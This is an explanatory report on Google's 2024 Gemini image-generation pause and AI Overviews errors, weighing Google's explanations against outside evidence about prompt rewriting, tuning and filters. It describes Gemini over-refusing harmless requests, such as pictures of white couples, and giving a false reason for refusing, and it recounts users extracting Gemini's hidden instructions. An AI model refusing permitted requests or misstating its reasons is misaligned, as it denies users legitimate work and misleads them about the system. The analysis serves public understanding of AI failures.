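# Google's 2024 Gemini image pause and AI Overviews fixes: what Google said was wrong and what the evidence shows

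## The two features and where a fault in them can lie

In 2024 Google twice released a generative AI feature to the public and restricted it within weeks. One was an image generator in Gemini, Google's chatbot. The other was AI Overviews, which puts generated answers with links at the top of some Google Search results pages. In both cases users found faults and posted screenshots on social media, and Google then published a statement explaining what had gone wrong.

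Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The main launch post, Google's *Bard’s latest updates*, promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals" from a typed description. A week later Google renamed the chatbot Gemini. By 21 February users were sharing pictures with plain historical errors. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) described Nazi soldiers with black skin and American Founding Fathers with a far wider range of skin tones than the real ones had. Quartz reported that a request for an "image of a pope" had produced a female pope and a Black pope. Other users complained that the tool would not draw white people when asked. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as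 complaints surge*, reproduced a post by a man who had tried and failed to get a picture of a white male.

Google apologised on 21 February and paused the generation of images of people the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which Google published on the 23rd, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan blamed the way Google had tuned the feature and a model that had become too cautious. Google restored the generation of images of people in late August, with a newer image model.

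Google tested AI Overviews for longer, running it from May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience, according to PPC Land. It began opening the feature to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. In *Generative AI in Search* (2024), published that day, Elizabeth Reid, who ran Google Search, said she expected it to reach hundreds of millions of people that week. The errors surfaced within days. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, the feature suggested one a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). Business Today's *Google criticised as AI Overview makes errors saying Obama is Muslim* (2024) quoted users' screenshots in which the feature recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of nontoxic glue" to the sauce if cheese would not stick to pizza. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews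 under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* traced the rocks answer to the satirical newspaper The Onion and the glue answer to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment.

Google said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake. The answers about rocks and glue are reliable examples because Google acknowledged both. An Associated Press reporter obtained another by typing in the query, and Newsday printed it. That answer said astronauts had met cats on the moon and played with them. On 30 May, Reid announced more than a dozen technical changes and attributed the errors mainly to odd queries, misread pages and a shortage of serious sources.

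### From a request to a picture

"Gemini" is the name of both the chatbot and the family of large language models behind it. These models are trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The pictures came from a separate model, Imagen 2. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* described it as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an image that fits the text remains. Google also listed protections, including guardrails against violent or sexually explicit pictures and filters against pictures of named people.

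How a request got from the chat window to Imagen 2 is less certain. The fullest account is Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* (Pirate Wires, March 2024). According to Solana's sources, the chat model first detected that the user wanted a picture and sent the request to a smaller language model used only for prompt rewriting, which means changing or expanding a user's request, usually out of the user's sight, before it reaches the image model. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become several requests, one for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, another for an African American woman holding a wrench. The image model then received the rewritten text. Safety checks ran on the text before any image was generated and again on the finished images, and the user received the images that passed.

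Solana relied on unnamed employees and wrote as an open opponent of Google's diversity policies. Google did not mention a rewriting step in its launch posts or in Raghavan's explanation. So Solana's account deserves some caution, more for its details than for its outline.

Solana reported that Google had a diversity "preamble" several pages long and that a third language model used it to produce artificial examples. Google then reportedly trained the rewriting model on those examples using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, a written policy was trained into the parameters of one model, and the image model never had to change. Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could cover all of this. Tuning means adjusting how a system behaves after its main training, either by training it further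 or by writing instructions, and Raghavan did not specify which Google had done.

### From a query to an overview

The path of a search query is better documented because the US government's antitrust case against Google made internal documents and sworn testimony public.

A trigger rule decides whether a query gets an AI Overview. Google says in its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, that overviews "often don't trigger". According to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Reid testified that an overview appears when Google considers it "both high quality information and a net add to the page". The court also cited testimony that the decision depends partly on signals from the search results.

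Retrieval is the step that selects relevant web pages and gives their text to the model alongside the question, so that the model can write its answer from them. It is meant to compensate for the limits of language models, which on their own have only their training data to draw on and tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions. *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (Durrett, 2025), a set of slides he presented as an expert witness against Google, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 38.2% of a set of short factual questions without search.

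Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, an internal draft from June 2024 that became a trial exhibit, says that the company's "core web ranking systems" supply the supporting pages. In the trial record, however, Durrett listed a system called FastSearch among those that AI Overviews uses. The court found that FastSearch is faster than ordinary Search but fetches fewer documents, with somewhat lower quality. The pages behind an overview may therefore not be exactly the ones that the full ranking would have put first.

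A version of Gemini customised for Search then writes the answer. Durrett said it was called MAGIT internally and described it as a Gemini base model that Google had trained further on query data and on producing text in the format of an overview. Finally, Google applies its content policies for Search. According to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google uses automatic systems to keep out answers that break these policies and takes action on those that get through.

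Much of this detail dates from 2025, a year after the AI Overviews answers about rocks and glue. The June 2024 draft has the same outline, often in the same sentences, so the broad sequence was very probably the same in May 2024. It is less clear whether FastSearch and MAGIT already played the same part.

### Five layers and one cactus

A layer is a part of an AI product where a fault or a fix can lie. Five of them matter for these two features:

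- the model weights, which are the numerical parameters that training sets and that determine how a model responds to any input
- the instructions, meaning text that the developer supplies to a model along with the user's request
- retrieval
- the trigger rule
- the output filters, which check or remove a finished answer or picture.

Google and Solana describe the image tool as having no retrieval step. Its rewriting model had its own weights and instructions, so a fault could also lie in either of those.

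A hypothetical example shows why the layer matters. Suppose someone asks Google how often to oil a cactus. Hardly anyone has written about this seriously, but a forum user once joked that a cactus needs a spoonful of olive oil every Sunday, and the AI Overview presents the joke as advice. Google could prevent this answer at any of the five layers.

| Layer | A possible fix | What would stay unfixed |
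|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | Google shows no overview when a question has few serious pages behind it. | The joke still ranks high, and the model would repeat it for any query that slips past the rule. |
| Retrieval | Google keeps forum posts out of the pages it gives the model. | A joke on a garden shop's blog would still get through, and sound advice from forums is lost. |
| Instructions | Google adds a line telling the model to disregard jokes. | The line helps only with jokes that the model can already detect, and only in products that include the line. |
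| Model weights | Google trains the model further on examples of satire. | The joke still reaches the model, and the training may not carry over to humour of another kind. |
| Output filter | Google removes any answer that recommends oil for a cactus. | Everything upstream is as before, and tomorrow's answer may recommend milk. |

All five fixes look much the same to someone who repeats the search, because the olive oil is gone in each case. An outsider can learn somewhat more by varying the query. If the overview disappears for every question about cactus care, Google probably changed the trigger rule. If an overview still appears but cites a botanical garden, retrieval has probably changed. If the oil comes back when the user writes "succulent" instead of "cactus", someone has blocked a phrase. None of this is proof, because Google can change several layers at once without announcing any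 of the changes.

The February 2024 pause was the bluntest fix of this sort. Google stopped the app from making images of people, regardless of the request or what the model would have drawn. This ended the bad pictures immediately but did not by itself show which layer had produced them.

The layer where a fault lies also determines which other products it can affect. When Google put Imagen 2 into the chatbot, it also offered the model through an experimental tool called ImageFX and, for business customers, through its cloud service Vertex AI. A fault in Imagen 2's weights could have affected all three, while a fault in the chatbot's rewriting step would have affected only the chatbot. Durrett described Gemini base models as the building blocks of both AI Overviews and the Gemini app, so a weakness in a base model can affect both products, while a badly set trigger rule affects only the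 overviews.

### Patches and claims

We can know which layer failed without knowing what the developer has learned from the failure or admitted. A surface patch stops a bad output without changing what the developer claims about the model. A revised claim is a published change to what the developer says about a model's behaviour or safety, made because of new evidence. "Surface" describes what happens to the claim, however deep the engineering. If Google retrained the cactus model at great expense but described it exactly as before, the retraining would be a surface patch. Google could also only tighten the trigger rule and publish a statement that the model often mistakes jokes for advice, which would be a revised claim that other people who build on the model could act on.

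Safety engineers tie claims to evidence more strictly by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out each step so that critics can challenge the steps one at a time, and a finding that undermines a step is called a defeater. Google did not present either of its 2024 posts as a safety case, but the posts contain claims that could serve as steps in one. In the post of 30 May, Google wrote that overviews are "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results". A safety argument that relies on this claim must also show that what the top results back up is usually sound. The cactus answer would be a defeater for that second step, because its advice is wrong even though it comes from a high-ranking source. Blocking that one answer would not be enough, because a developer who keeps a safety case has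 to answer a defeater by repairing the argument or claiming less.

Each episode raises two questions. The first is which part Google blamed: the model's tuning, the instructions given to the model, the retrieval of sources, or the rules for when an answer appears. The second is whether Google changed any of its claims about its models or only repaired the two products.

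## Google's explanation of the image failures

Google's fullest account of the faulty images is a short post that Prabhakar Raghavan published on 23 February 2024, the day after the pause. Only two of its sentences identify a cause. Other executives added to this account over the following weeks, mostly in speeches or notes to staff, and they did not all give the same cause.

Raghavan said Google wanted the tool to show a range of people when a prompt didn't specify who they should be, such as a request for football players or someone walking a dog, because its users live all over the world. But he said users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Google had tuned the feature to show a range, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan said the model had also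 become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

### Wrong pictures and refused requests

If a user asks for German soldiers in 1943 and gets a Black man in Nazi uniform, the tool has accepted the request but got the content wrong. Refusing a request for a white veterinarian with a dog is a different fault, called over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because the system wrongly treats it as sensitive.

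The two faults could easily have come from different parts of the system. An instruction that adds variety to every request for people would produce wrong content, and so would a rewriting model that had learned to do the same in training. A refusal can happen before any image model runs, if the chat model doesn't pass the request on or a check on the text blocks it, or at the end, if a filter rejects the finished pictures. Google's engineers could therefore have deleted every instruction about diversity and still had the refusals. They could also have relaxed the refusals and produced more wrong pictures, because the tool would then have generated pictures for requests it used to block.

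Raghavan's account does not explain why Gemini seemed to refuse requests for white people more than others. Users complained about those refusals above all, and NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported that the tool often thwarted such requests. A model that had simply become too cautious about race should have refused "a Black teacher in a classroom" about as often as the white veterinarian. If the refusals really fell mostly on one group, something other than general caution must have made the system treat the groups differently. Complaints on social media don't measure how often each kind of request was refused, and people who suspected an anti-white bias had more reason to try requests for white people. On this point, Raghavan wrote only that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

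The phrase "over time" is also odd, because the feature had been public for only three weeks. A trained model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so it does not grow more cautious by itself. Google must have changed something, either during successive rounds of tuning before the launch or afterward, and each change presumably looked sensible on its own. Raghavan wrote as though the model had become more cautious without the company noticing, and it may well have felt that way, but he did not describe or date the changes.

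Near the end, Raghavan offered a more general excuse, that hallucinations are a known problem with all large language models. A hallucination is something plausible but false that a model makes up because it lacks knowledge. The term does not fit these pictures, which Raghavan himself said resulted from Google's deliberate tuning. He also recommended Google Search for reliable information on current events. Less than three months later, Google put AI-generated answers at the top of its search results.

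### Which model, and tuned how

Early in the post, Raghavan described the Gemini app as "separate from Search, our underlying AI models, and our other products". In the next sentence he wrote that Google had built the image feature on top of Imagen 2, so he cannot have meant that the app was independent of Google's models. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that "the model" had grown too cautious.

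He did not identify this model. It is unlikely to be Imagen 2, which turns text into pictures and does not converse. He more likely meant the language model that talks to the user or, if Mike Solana's sources described the system correctly, the smaller model that rewrote requests.

The two phrases would be consistent if "underlying AI models" meant the general-purpose models before the app's developers adjusted them, and "the model" meant the adjusted version. On this reading Raghavan did not contradict himself, but his sentence offered much less reassurance than a casual reader would take from it. An adjusted model inherits most of its behaviour from the base model, so a fault that appeared in the app could also have been in the base model. A business using Imagen 2 through Google's cloud service that month could not have learned from the post whether the service had the same problem.

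The separation is also too neat because Google tuned the feature to offset a problem that may have been in the image model itself. According to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, the researchers who developed the original Imagen warned in 2022 that such tools raise concerns about "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and Google withheld a public demo partly for that reason. NPR attributed the bias to large image datasets, many of which consist mostly of pictures of white people or depict most doctors as men. A model trained on such data tends to reproduce the skew. If Imagen 2 had this tendency, its weights had a fault before the correction did. Raghavan wrote about the correction and only hinted at the skew.

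"Tuned" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean further training or written instructions. Raghavan also used the word for the protections against violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. When Google launched the feature, it described those protections as guardrails and filters, which need not involve any training. So he was probably using "tuned" loosely, for almost anything that engineers do to a system after its main training.

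Journalists gave different accounts of what Google had left unexplained. NPR wrote that Google had "fine-tuned" the generator, which usually means giving a model further training. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, blamed "over-aggressive RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. In *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, Albergotti (2024), technology editor of the news site Semafor, attributed the trouble to errors in fine-tuning and, in the next sentence, to software guardrails on top of the model. These are two different diagnoses, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and such guardrails do not.

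It matters whether the failures came from an instruction or from training, because Google can edit an instruction quickly, while trained behavior is harder to remove cleanly. The text that users later got Gemini to produce is relevant to this question.

### Hassabis and Pichai

Google's people agreed from the beginning that the variety of people in Gemini's pictures was deliberate. In an early statement on X, reported by 9to5Google, the company called this variety "generally a good thing" but said it was "missing the mark" for historical scenes. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote in a post he later deleted that Google had overcorrected while trying to counter bias in AI, according to Quartz.

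Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which developed both Gemini and Imagen 2. At a trade conference in Barcelona on 26 February, he said that Google had wanted to show a "universal range of possibilities". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) quoted him as saying that this "well-intended feature" had been "applied, it turns out, too bluntly", and that he hoped to have the tool back within a few weeks. This matches Raghavan's complaint about tuning that ignored context. Hassabis also seems to describe something Google had added on top of a model, but the word "bluntly" is weak evidence of the cause, and he had an obvious interest in the fault lying outside the models his unit made.

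He also gave a less convincing reason. According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), he said it was difficult to launch a "multi-modal" system, which handles both text and images, and called this one of the "nuances" of advanced AI. But Imagen 2 generated the pictures, not the Gemini model. A rule that adds diverse people to a request without checking whether the request is about the eighteenth century would fail in the same way however advanced the model was.

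Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further than either of them in a memo to staff on 27 February, which Albergotti printed in full. Raghavan had called the pictures inaccurate, offensive, embarrassing and wrong. Pichai wrote that Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". His memo also covered text, referring to "problematic text and image responses". By then users were also sharing Gemini's written answers. In one, Gemini had compared Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. In another, which NPR reported, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

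The answer about Stalin cannot have come from an image model or a rule about the people in pictures. Either Google had two unrelated problems that surfaced in the same week, or the text and image problems had a common source, such as a shared policy or a similar choice of training examples. Raghavan's explanation covers only the pictures. The Dispatch argued that Gemini's creators had given the text model a generally progressive bias in training, but found it unclear whether they had done so deliberately or as a side effect of optimising too hard for human approval. Pichai did not address the question, but he praised "foundational advances in our underlying models" in the same memo, so he too treated the models as separate from the app's problems.

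### What Brin said about pictures and about text

Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder and board member, spoke on 2 March at AGI House in Hillsborough, California, where developers were trying out a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to CNBC's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin says in rare public appearance* (2024), which drew on a recording, he gave some of his answers as personal views. The first question was about the Gemini pictures.

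Brin said only briefly that Google had "definitely messed up" on the pictures, and that he thought it was "mostly due to just not thorough testing". He then said the pictures had prompted people to test the text models in depth, and nearly all the rest of his answer was about those models. Reporters largely missed the change of subject. CNBC presented his remark that Google did not fully understand why the model "leans left" as a comment on the problems behind the flawed images. Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2024) Fortune article, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, also moved between the pictures and the text without separating them.

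Two transcripts of the session agree on the order of Brin's remarks and on the figures. *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024) is machine-generated and garbled in places, with "means left" for "leans left". *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, is a tidied version.

Brin said that any text model, whether Google's, ChatGPT or Grok, will produce some strange answers that feel far left if people push it hard enough. He described the lean that Google had not intended or "fully understood" as a separate effect, specific to the model in its app. If the newsletter's editors filled a gap in the recording correctly, he admitted that this model needed work. He expected Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not yet in the public app, to show little of this lean.

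Brin's last remark is the most useful for locating the fault. If 1.5 Pro did not lean the same way, the cause was more likely something Google had done to the app's version than something common to all its models. That would give some support, at least for text, to Raghavan's distinction between the app and the underlying models. But Brin was reporting an expectation, and he acknowledged that Google had not thoroughly tested 1.5 Pro for this, even though he had just blamed the image failures on poor testing.

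Brin also said that over the past week the model should have become "at least 80% better of the test cases that we've covered". CNBC paraphrased this as an improvement of "as much as 80%" on certain internal tests, which turned his minimum into a maximum. Both versions are hard to interpret. "80% better" could mean that bad answers fell from 50 in 100 to 10, or that 80 of the 100 answers improved slightly. The test cases also probably included the embarrassing questions that users had already made famous. NPR found that Gemini now answered the question about Stalin by describing famines, executions and the Gulag. This answer is plainly better, but nobody outside Google could tell whether engineers had corrected a general tendency or only that reply.

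The same percentage came up at a staff meeting in March. CNBC, which obtained audio of the meeting, reported that Raghavan praised the Gemini teams for working up to 120 hours a week to correct the image tool, and that they had fixed roughly 80% of its issues in ten days. Ten days after the pause was about the weekend when Brin spoke. The match may be a coincidence, or both men may have been citing the same internal figure. If they were, at least one of them described it wrongly, because Brin applied it to text and Raghavan applied it to images.

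### Review before the launch

Brin's remark about testing is consistent with a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources inside the company, which SiliconANGLE relayed in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Google reportedly allowed the tool to draw people only after several internal reviews, but those reviews did not cover "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results".

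No review could cover every possible request, but popes and Founding Fathers are ordinary subjects, so their omission from this one needs explaining. An essay in TIME described the episode as a failure to build for foreseeable use, but credited Gemini's developers with considering errors that fall hardest on groups subject to discrimination. The reviewers may plausibly have been looking for the opposite failure, too many white faces. If they had requested doctors, football players and people walking dogs, then counted the white faces, the tool would have passed easily, and the tuning that spoiled the historical pictures would have improved its score.

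Insiders also said that the problems had slipped past testing in a rush to ship, according to an article in The Verge summarised in Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess*. Google had reportedly used an older, separate image model to release the feature sooner. Hassabis's researchers built the models and Raghavan's organisation put them into products, and the two groups were poorly coordinated. These details need some care, because Benzinga wrote its summary partly with an AI tool and reported that Brin admitted Google had rushed, which he did not say in his answer about the pictures. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, one anonymous source also complained that no "forcing function" made the generative AI team work with the team responsible for fairness.

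Better testing might well have kept the feature from the public until Google had fixed it, but inadequate testing explains only how the fault reached users. Brin's explanation is therefore compatible with Raghavan's and doesn't show which layer was at fault.

### What the repairs could reach

In his memo of 27 February, five days after the pause, Pichai wrote that Google was already seeing "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts". Five days is too short to retrain a large model from scratch, so any real improvement must have come from edited instructions, changed filters or a short round of further training. Albergotti described the improvement as progress with Gemini's guardrails, but Pichai did not use the word "guardrails" in his memo.

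Most of what Pichai promised next was about how Google decides to release things, including structural changes, better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. These measures don't change any layer directly, but they make it more likely that someone notices a fault in any layer before the public does. Pichai also promised "technical recommendations", which might mean a change to any layer, and "updated product guidelines". If Solana was right that Google turned a written diversity policy into training examples, then a new policy could have led to a differently trained rewriting model.

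The structural changes came in April. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that Google would move the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing. It was also standardising launch requirements for features that use AI and expanding its red-teaming.

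The reorganisation may not show what Google thought caused the image failures. Pichai did not mention the pictures in his note. He presented the changes as a way to work faster and simplify decisions, and he also announced a merger of Google's devices team with the team behind Android and Chrome, which had nothing to do with the affair, so Google may have wanted these changes anyway. Still, moving the Responsible AI teams to join the people who build models makes more sense if some of the trouble begins in the models. If Google had believed that the fault lay only in the app, the natural remedy would have been the launch requirements, which apply to products.

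Pichai made the clearest reference to a layer of the system in May, when he said, "From the ground up we are retraining these models," in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Google's Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024). The article described him as having ordered a complete rebuild. Retraining changes a model's weights, and none of the earlier statements by Raghavan, Hassabis or Brin had named training as the remedy. Pichai's statement also seems to conflict with Raghavan's assurance that the app was separate from the underlying models, but Pichai did not specify which models he meant. He may have meant the app's own tuned versions, in which case there is no conflict, or the next image generator, which Google could have been training anyway. Alternatively, Google may have concluded by May that new instructions and filters were not enough.

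The delay is weak evidence for the last possibility. Hassabis had expected the feature back within weeks, and in May Pichai again predicted a few weeks. Google restored it in late August, crediting technical improvements, better evaluations and red-teaming. If the teams really had fixed 80% of the issues by early March, the remaining 20% delayed the return of pictures of people for more than five months. Those may have been the hard cases, such as telling a request about history from one about the present, or Google may have preferred to wait for a newer image model after the public embarrassment.

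### How much the executives' word can settle

Statements like these are most credible when they go against the company's interests. Alphabet, Google's parent, had seen a selloff of about $90 billion in its shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Pichai gained nothing obvious by telling staff that the product had shown bias, and neither did Brin by calling the testing inadequate. We can also take it as settled that Google meant to show a range of people, because Krawczyk, Raghavan and Hassabis all said so, although blaming an accident in the training data would have been easier. This rules out the idea that the variety emerged from a model that nobody had steered.

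The executives' statements are weaker evidence about where the fault lay, because Google had a commercial interest in the answer. It was selling access to its models and preparing to put one of them into Search, so a fault confined to one app was much less damaging to admit than a fault in a model that other products used. Raghavan's distinction between the two may still be true, but Google would have wanted to draw it either way, so his statement is little evidence for it. The executives were also at some distance from the engineering. Brin conceded that the company did not fully understand the text model's behaviour, so they could not offer a precise diagnosis of it.

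Google could have tested fairly easily whether the errors came from the Gemini app or from Imagen 2. Its engineers could have sent the same few hundred requests, for popes and Vikings as well as dog-walkers, through the app and directly to Imagen 2, then counted the errors and refusals in each set. If the errors had appeared only in the app, the counts would have supported Raghavan's claim. None of the executives mentioned such a comparison.

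## What the images and the leaked instructions show

Google's executives published no test that could show which part of the system was at fault, so outsiders have had to rely on what Gemini produced for users in the three weeks before the pause. Users posted pictures, refusals and some text that they took to be Google's hidden instructions. Reporters at several outlets then tried similar requests and often got similar results, so the faults were real whether or not any particular screenshot was authentic.

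### The pictures

Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) traces the complaints to 9 February, when a Reddit user asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got what the user described as an Indian woman with dyed hair. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, drew a white woman from the same request.

The posts that went viral around 20 February were mostly about history. *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (The Washington Post, 2024) describes one in which a request for a portrait of a Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Adi Robertson of The Verge reported that a colleague who asked for a German soldier from 1943 got what looked like a white man, a Black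 man and an Asian woman.

Some of these images were more inaccurate than others. The Post pointed out that several contenders to become the next pope were Black African cardinals, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. A Black pope is therefore plausible, though the Church's rules exclude a female one. The images of senators were plainly wrong. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini produced "diverse" ones, including what appeared to be Black and Native American women, but no woman served in the Senate until 1922.

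Gemini also drew many people without adding variety. A Post reporter tried six ordinary requests, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and got white people each time. Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers and got groups of almost exclusively white men, while Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* describes a test of the same subject that produced people of colour. Gemini added no variety to images of Zulu warriors, samurai and mariachi bands, according to Brussels Signal (2024).

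### The paired requests

The refusals are better evidence than the pictures, because users often sent two requests that differed by a single word. Engadget reported that a request for a "glamour shot" of a couple worked for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not for white ones. The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies* reports the same result, with Gemini drawing Chinese and Black couples but not white ones, and DIGIT reproduced a post in which Gemini drew a Black king and queen but refused to draw a white pair. In the last two cases Gemini replied that it could not generate images of people "based on specific ethnicities", which was untrue, since it had drawn the Black couples on request.

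If Gemini refused one request and fulfilled a matching one for another race, that could be chance, because its answers varied between attempts. Several such pairs from different people, all showing the same pattern, are harder to explain by chance, although users had little reason to post pairs that Gemini treated equally. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* describes a more systematic test, in which reporters gave four chatbots the same requests about white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Gemini refused to show a picture of a "person" from any of the four groups, but when asked for a "family", it refused only the white one. In this small sample, any mention of race made a refusal more likely, and the word "white" made it more likely still.

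### Three possible causes

Google could have produced this pattern in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. It could have rewritten prompts to add a diversity instruction, meaning text that asks for people of varied race or gender. It could have trained the image model or the chat model further. Or it could have placed a separate filter in front of the image model to block sensitive requests.

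| Possible cause | Pictures to expect | Refusals to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting adds a diversity instruction | Varied people wherever the user left race or sex open, but not when the same image model gets the plain request | None |
| Further training of the image model | Varied people in every product that uses the model | None |
| Further training of the chat model | Varied people, if the chat model also writes the image requests | Refusals argued in varying words, with similar habits in written answers |
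| A separate sensitivity filter | No change to the pictures that get through | A stock message, set off by particular words |

### Why the pictures point to rewriting

The captions are one clue that words were added to users' requests. According to Know Your Meme, Gemini introduced some pictures as "featuring diverse American revolutionaries" when the user had asked only for American revolutionaries. Another user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined to draw them but offered a description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. Most likely the model was reading a longer request than the one the user had typed, and attributed the extra words to the user. Chatbots do garble conversations, so a single reply is only suggestive. But the user had not prompted the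 model to make up hidden instructions by asking about them.

*Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) describes a test of ImageFX, the other Google tool built on Imagen 2. The site's AI editor asked it for pictures of people in medieval England, and the results were historically accurate. If Google had trained variety into Imagen 2 itself, ImageFX should have shown it too. The test was informal and covered only one subject, and ImageFX may have had its own settings, but the result also supports Raghavan's claim that the fault was in the Gemini app.

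Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, gave the Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might have been generating perhaps ten pictures for each request and ranking those with darker skin first. Sorting wouldn't explain the captions. It also could only choose among pictures that Imagen 2 had already generated, and ten pictures from an unaltered request for a Founding Father would be unlikely to include a man in a Native American headdress.

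The images of Zulu warriors and samurai count against the simplest version of the rewriting theory, in which a few lines of code attach a random ethnicity to every person. That code would have varied the samurai as readily as the Vikings. A language model that decides when to add variety could easily treat them differently, either because it applied a loose instruction unevenly or because Google had trained it on lopsided examples. The images are good evidence that something rewrote the requests, but they don't show whether a written instruction or training made the rewriter behave as it did, because both would produce the same pictures.

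### What OpenAI had already done

OpenAI had announced a similar change to DALL-E in July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The change applied "at the system level" when a request described a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not explain how the change worked. According to Creative Collaboration's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, the system inserted words like "Black", "female" or "Asian" into requests without showing the user.

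OpenAI's 2022 rule, which applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race, would not have prevented Google's inaccurate historical images. "A pope" and "a German soldier in 1943" meet that condition just as "firefighter" does, so a system that followed the rule exactly would have varied race for all three. It would not have done so for "a white couple". Meta seems to have made the same mistake as Google, since Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* notes that Meta's image tool also attracted criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers. Because the two companies used different image models, a shared method is a more likely cause than either model.

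The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes OpenAI's later arrangement in much more detail. ChatGPT rewrote the user's request before passing it to the image model. OpenAI listed this rewriting separately from ChatGPT's refusals, the blocklists, and the classifiers that checked incoming text and finished pictures. After early users got pictures of mostly white, young and female people, OpenAI "tuned" the rewriting to specify more diverse people.

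It also compared several ways of doing this, using a score on which only the differences are meaningful. ChatGPT's original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) scored 60.8. A tuned system prompt scored 64.0, and the tuned prompt combined with a smaller, specially trained rewriting model scored 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned prompt alone to limit delay and complexity. The setup with the rewriting model looks a lot like the one Solana's sources described at Google.

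OpenAI's engineers used the word "tuned" when they had only edited written instructions. According to the Ars Technica article, Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, promised during the uproar that Google would "further tune" the feature for historical subjects. He could have meant no more than a similar edit. OpenAI also warned that rewriting a request may change its meaning, and reported that early versions had sometimes added people to scenes. It published this four months before Google launched image generation in its chatbot.

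### Instructions that users extracted

Some users got Gemini to produce what looked like its own instructions for images. McKay wrote in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that about two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had shared a way to see such text. Gostev observed that when the system modified a request, it explicitly added different ethnicities. During the uproar, someone on X claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe the system, and Ars Technica judged the description consistent with how developers usually instruct their models. It gave "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the inserted terms.

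A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. A language model produces likely text, and people had been discussing OpenAI's hidden diversity terms online since 2022, so a model could compose a convincing set of instructions from its training data. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), another Ars Technica repost, adds that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time it is asked the same question. In *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Platformer's columnist asked Gemini why chatbots modify requests to add diversity and got "a perfectly reasonable answer", but Gemini could have given the same answer even if it had never modified a request.

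Even a genuine transcript could be incomplete, because a model can copy out text it has been given but can't read its own weights or the instructions of another model further down the line. If Solana's sources are right that Google used its long diversity preamble only to produce training examples for the rewriting model, the preamble was absent when users chatted with Gemini, so nobody could have extracted it. If Gostev's text was genuine, Google must have given the running system written instructions in addition to those training examples, or instead of them.

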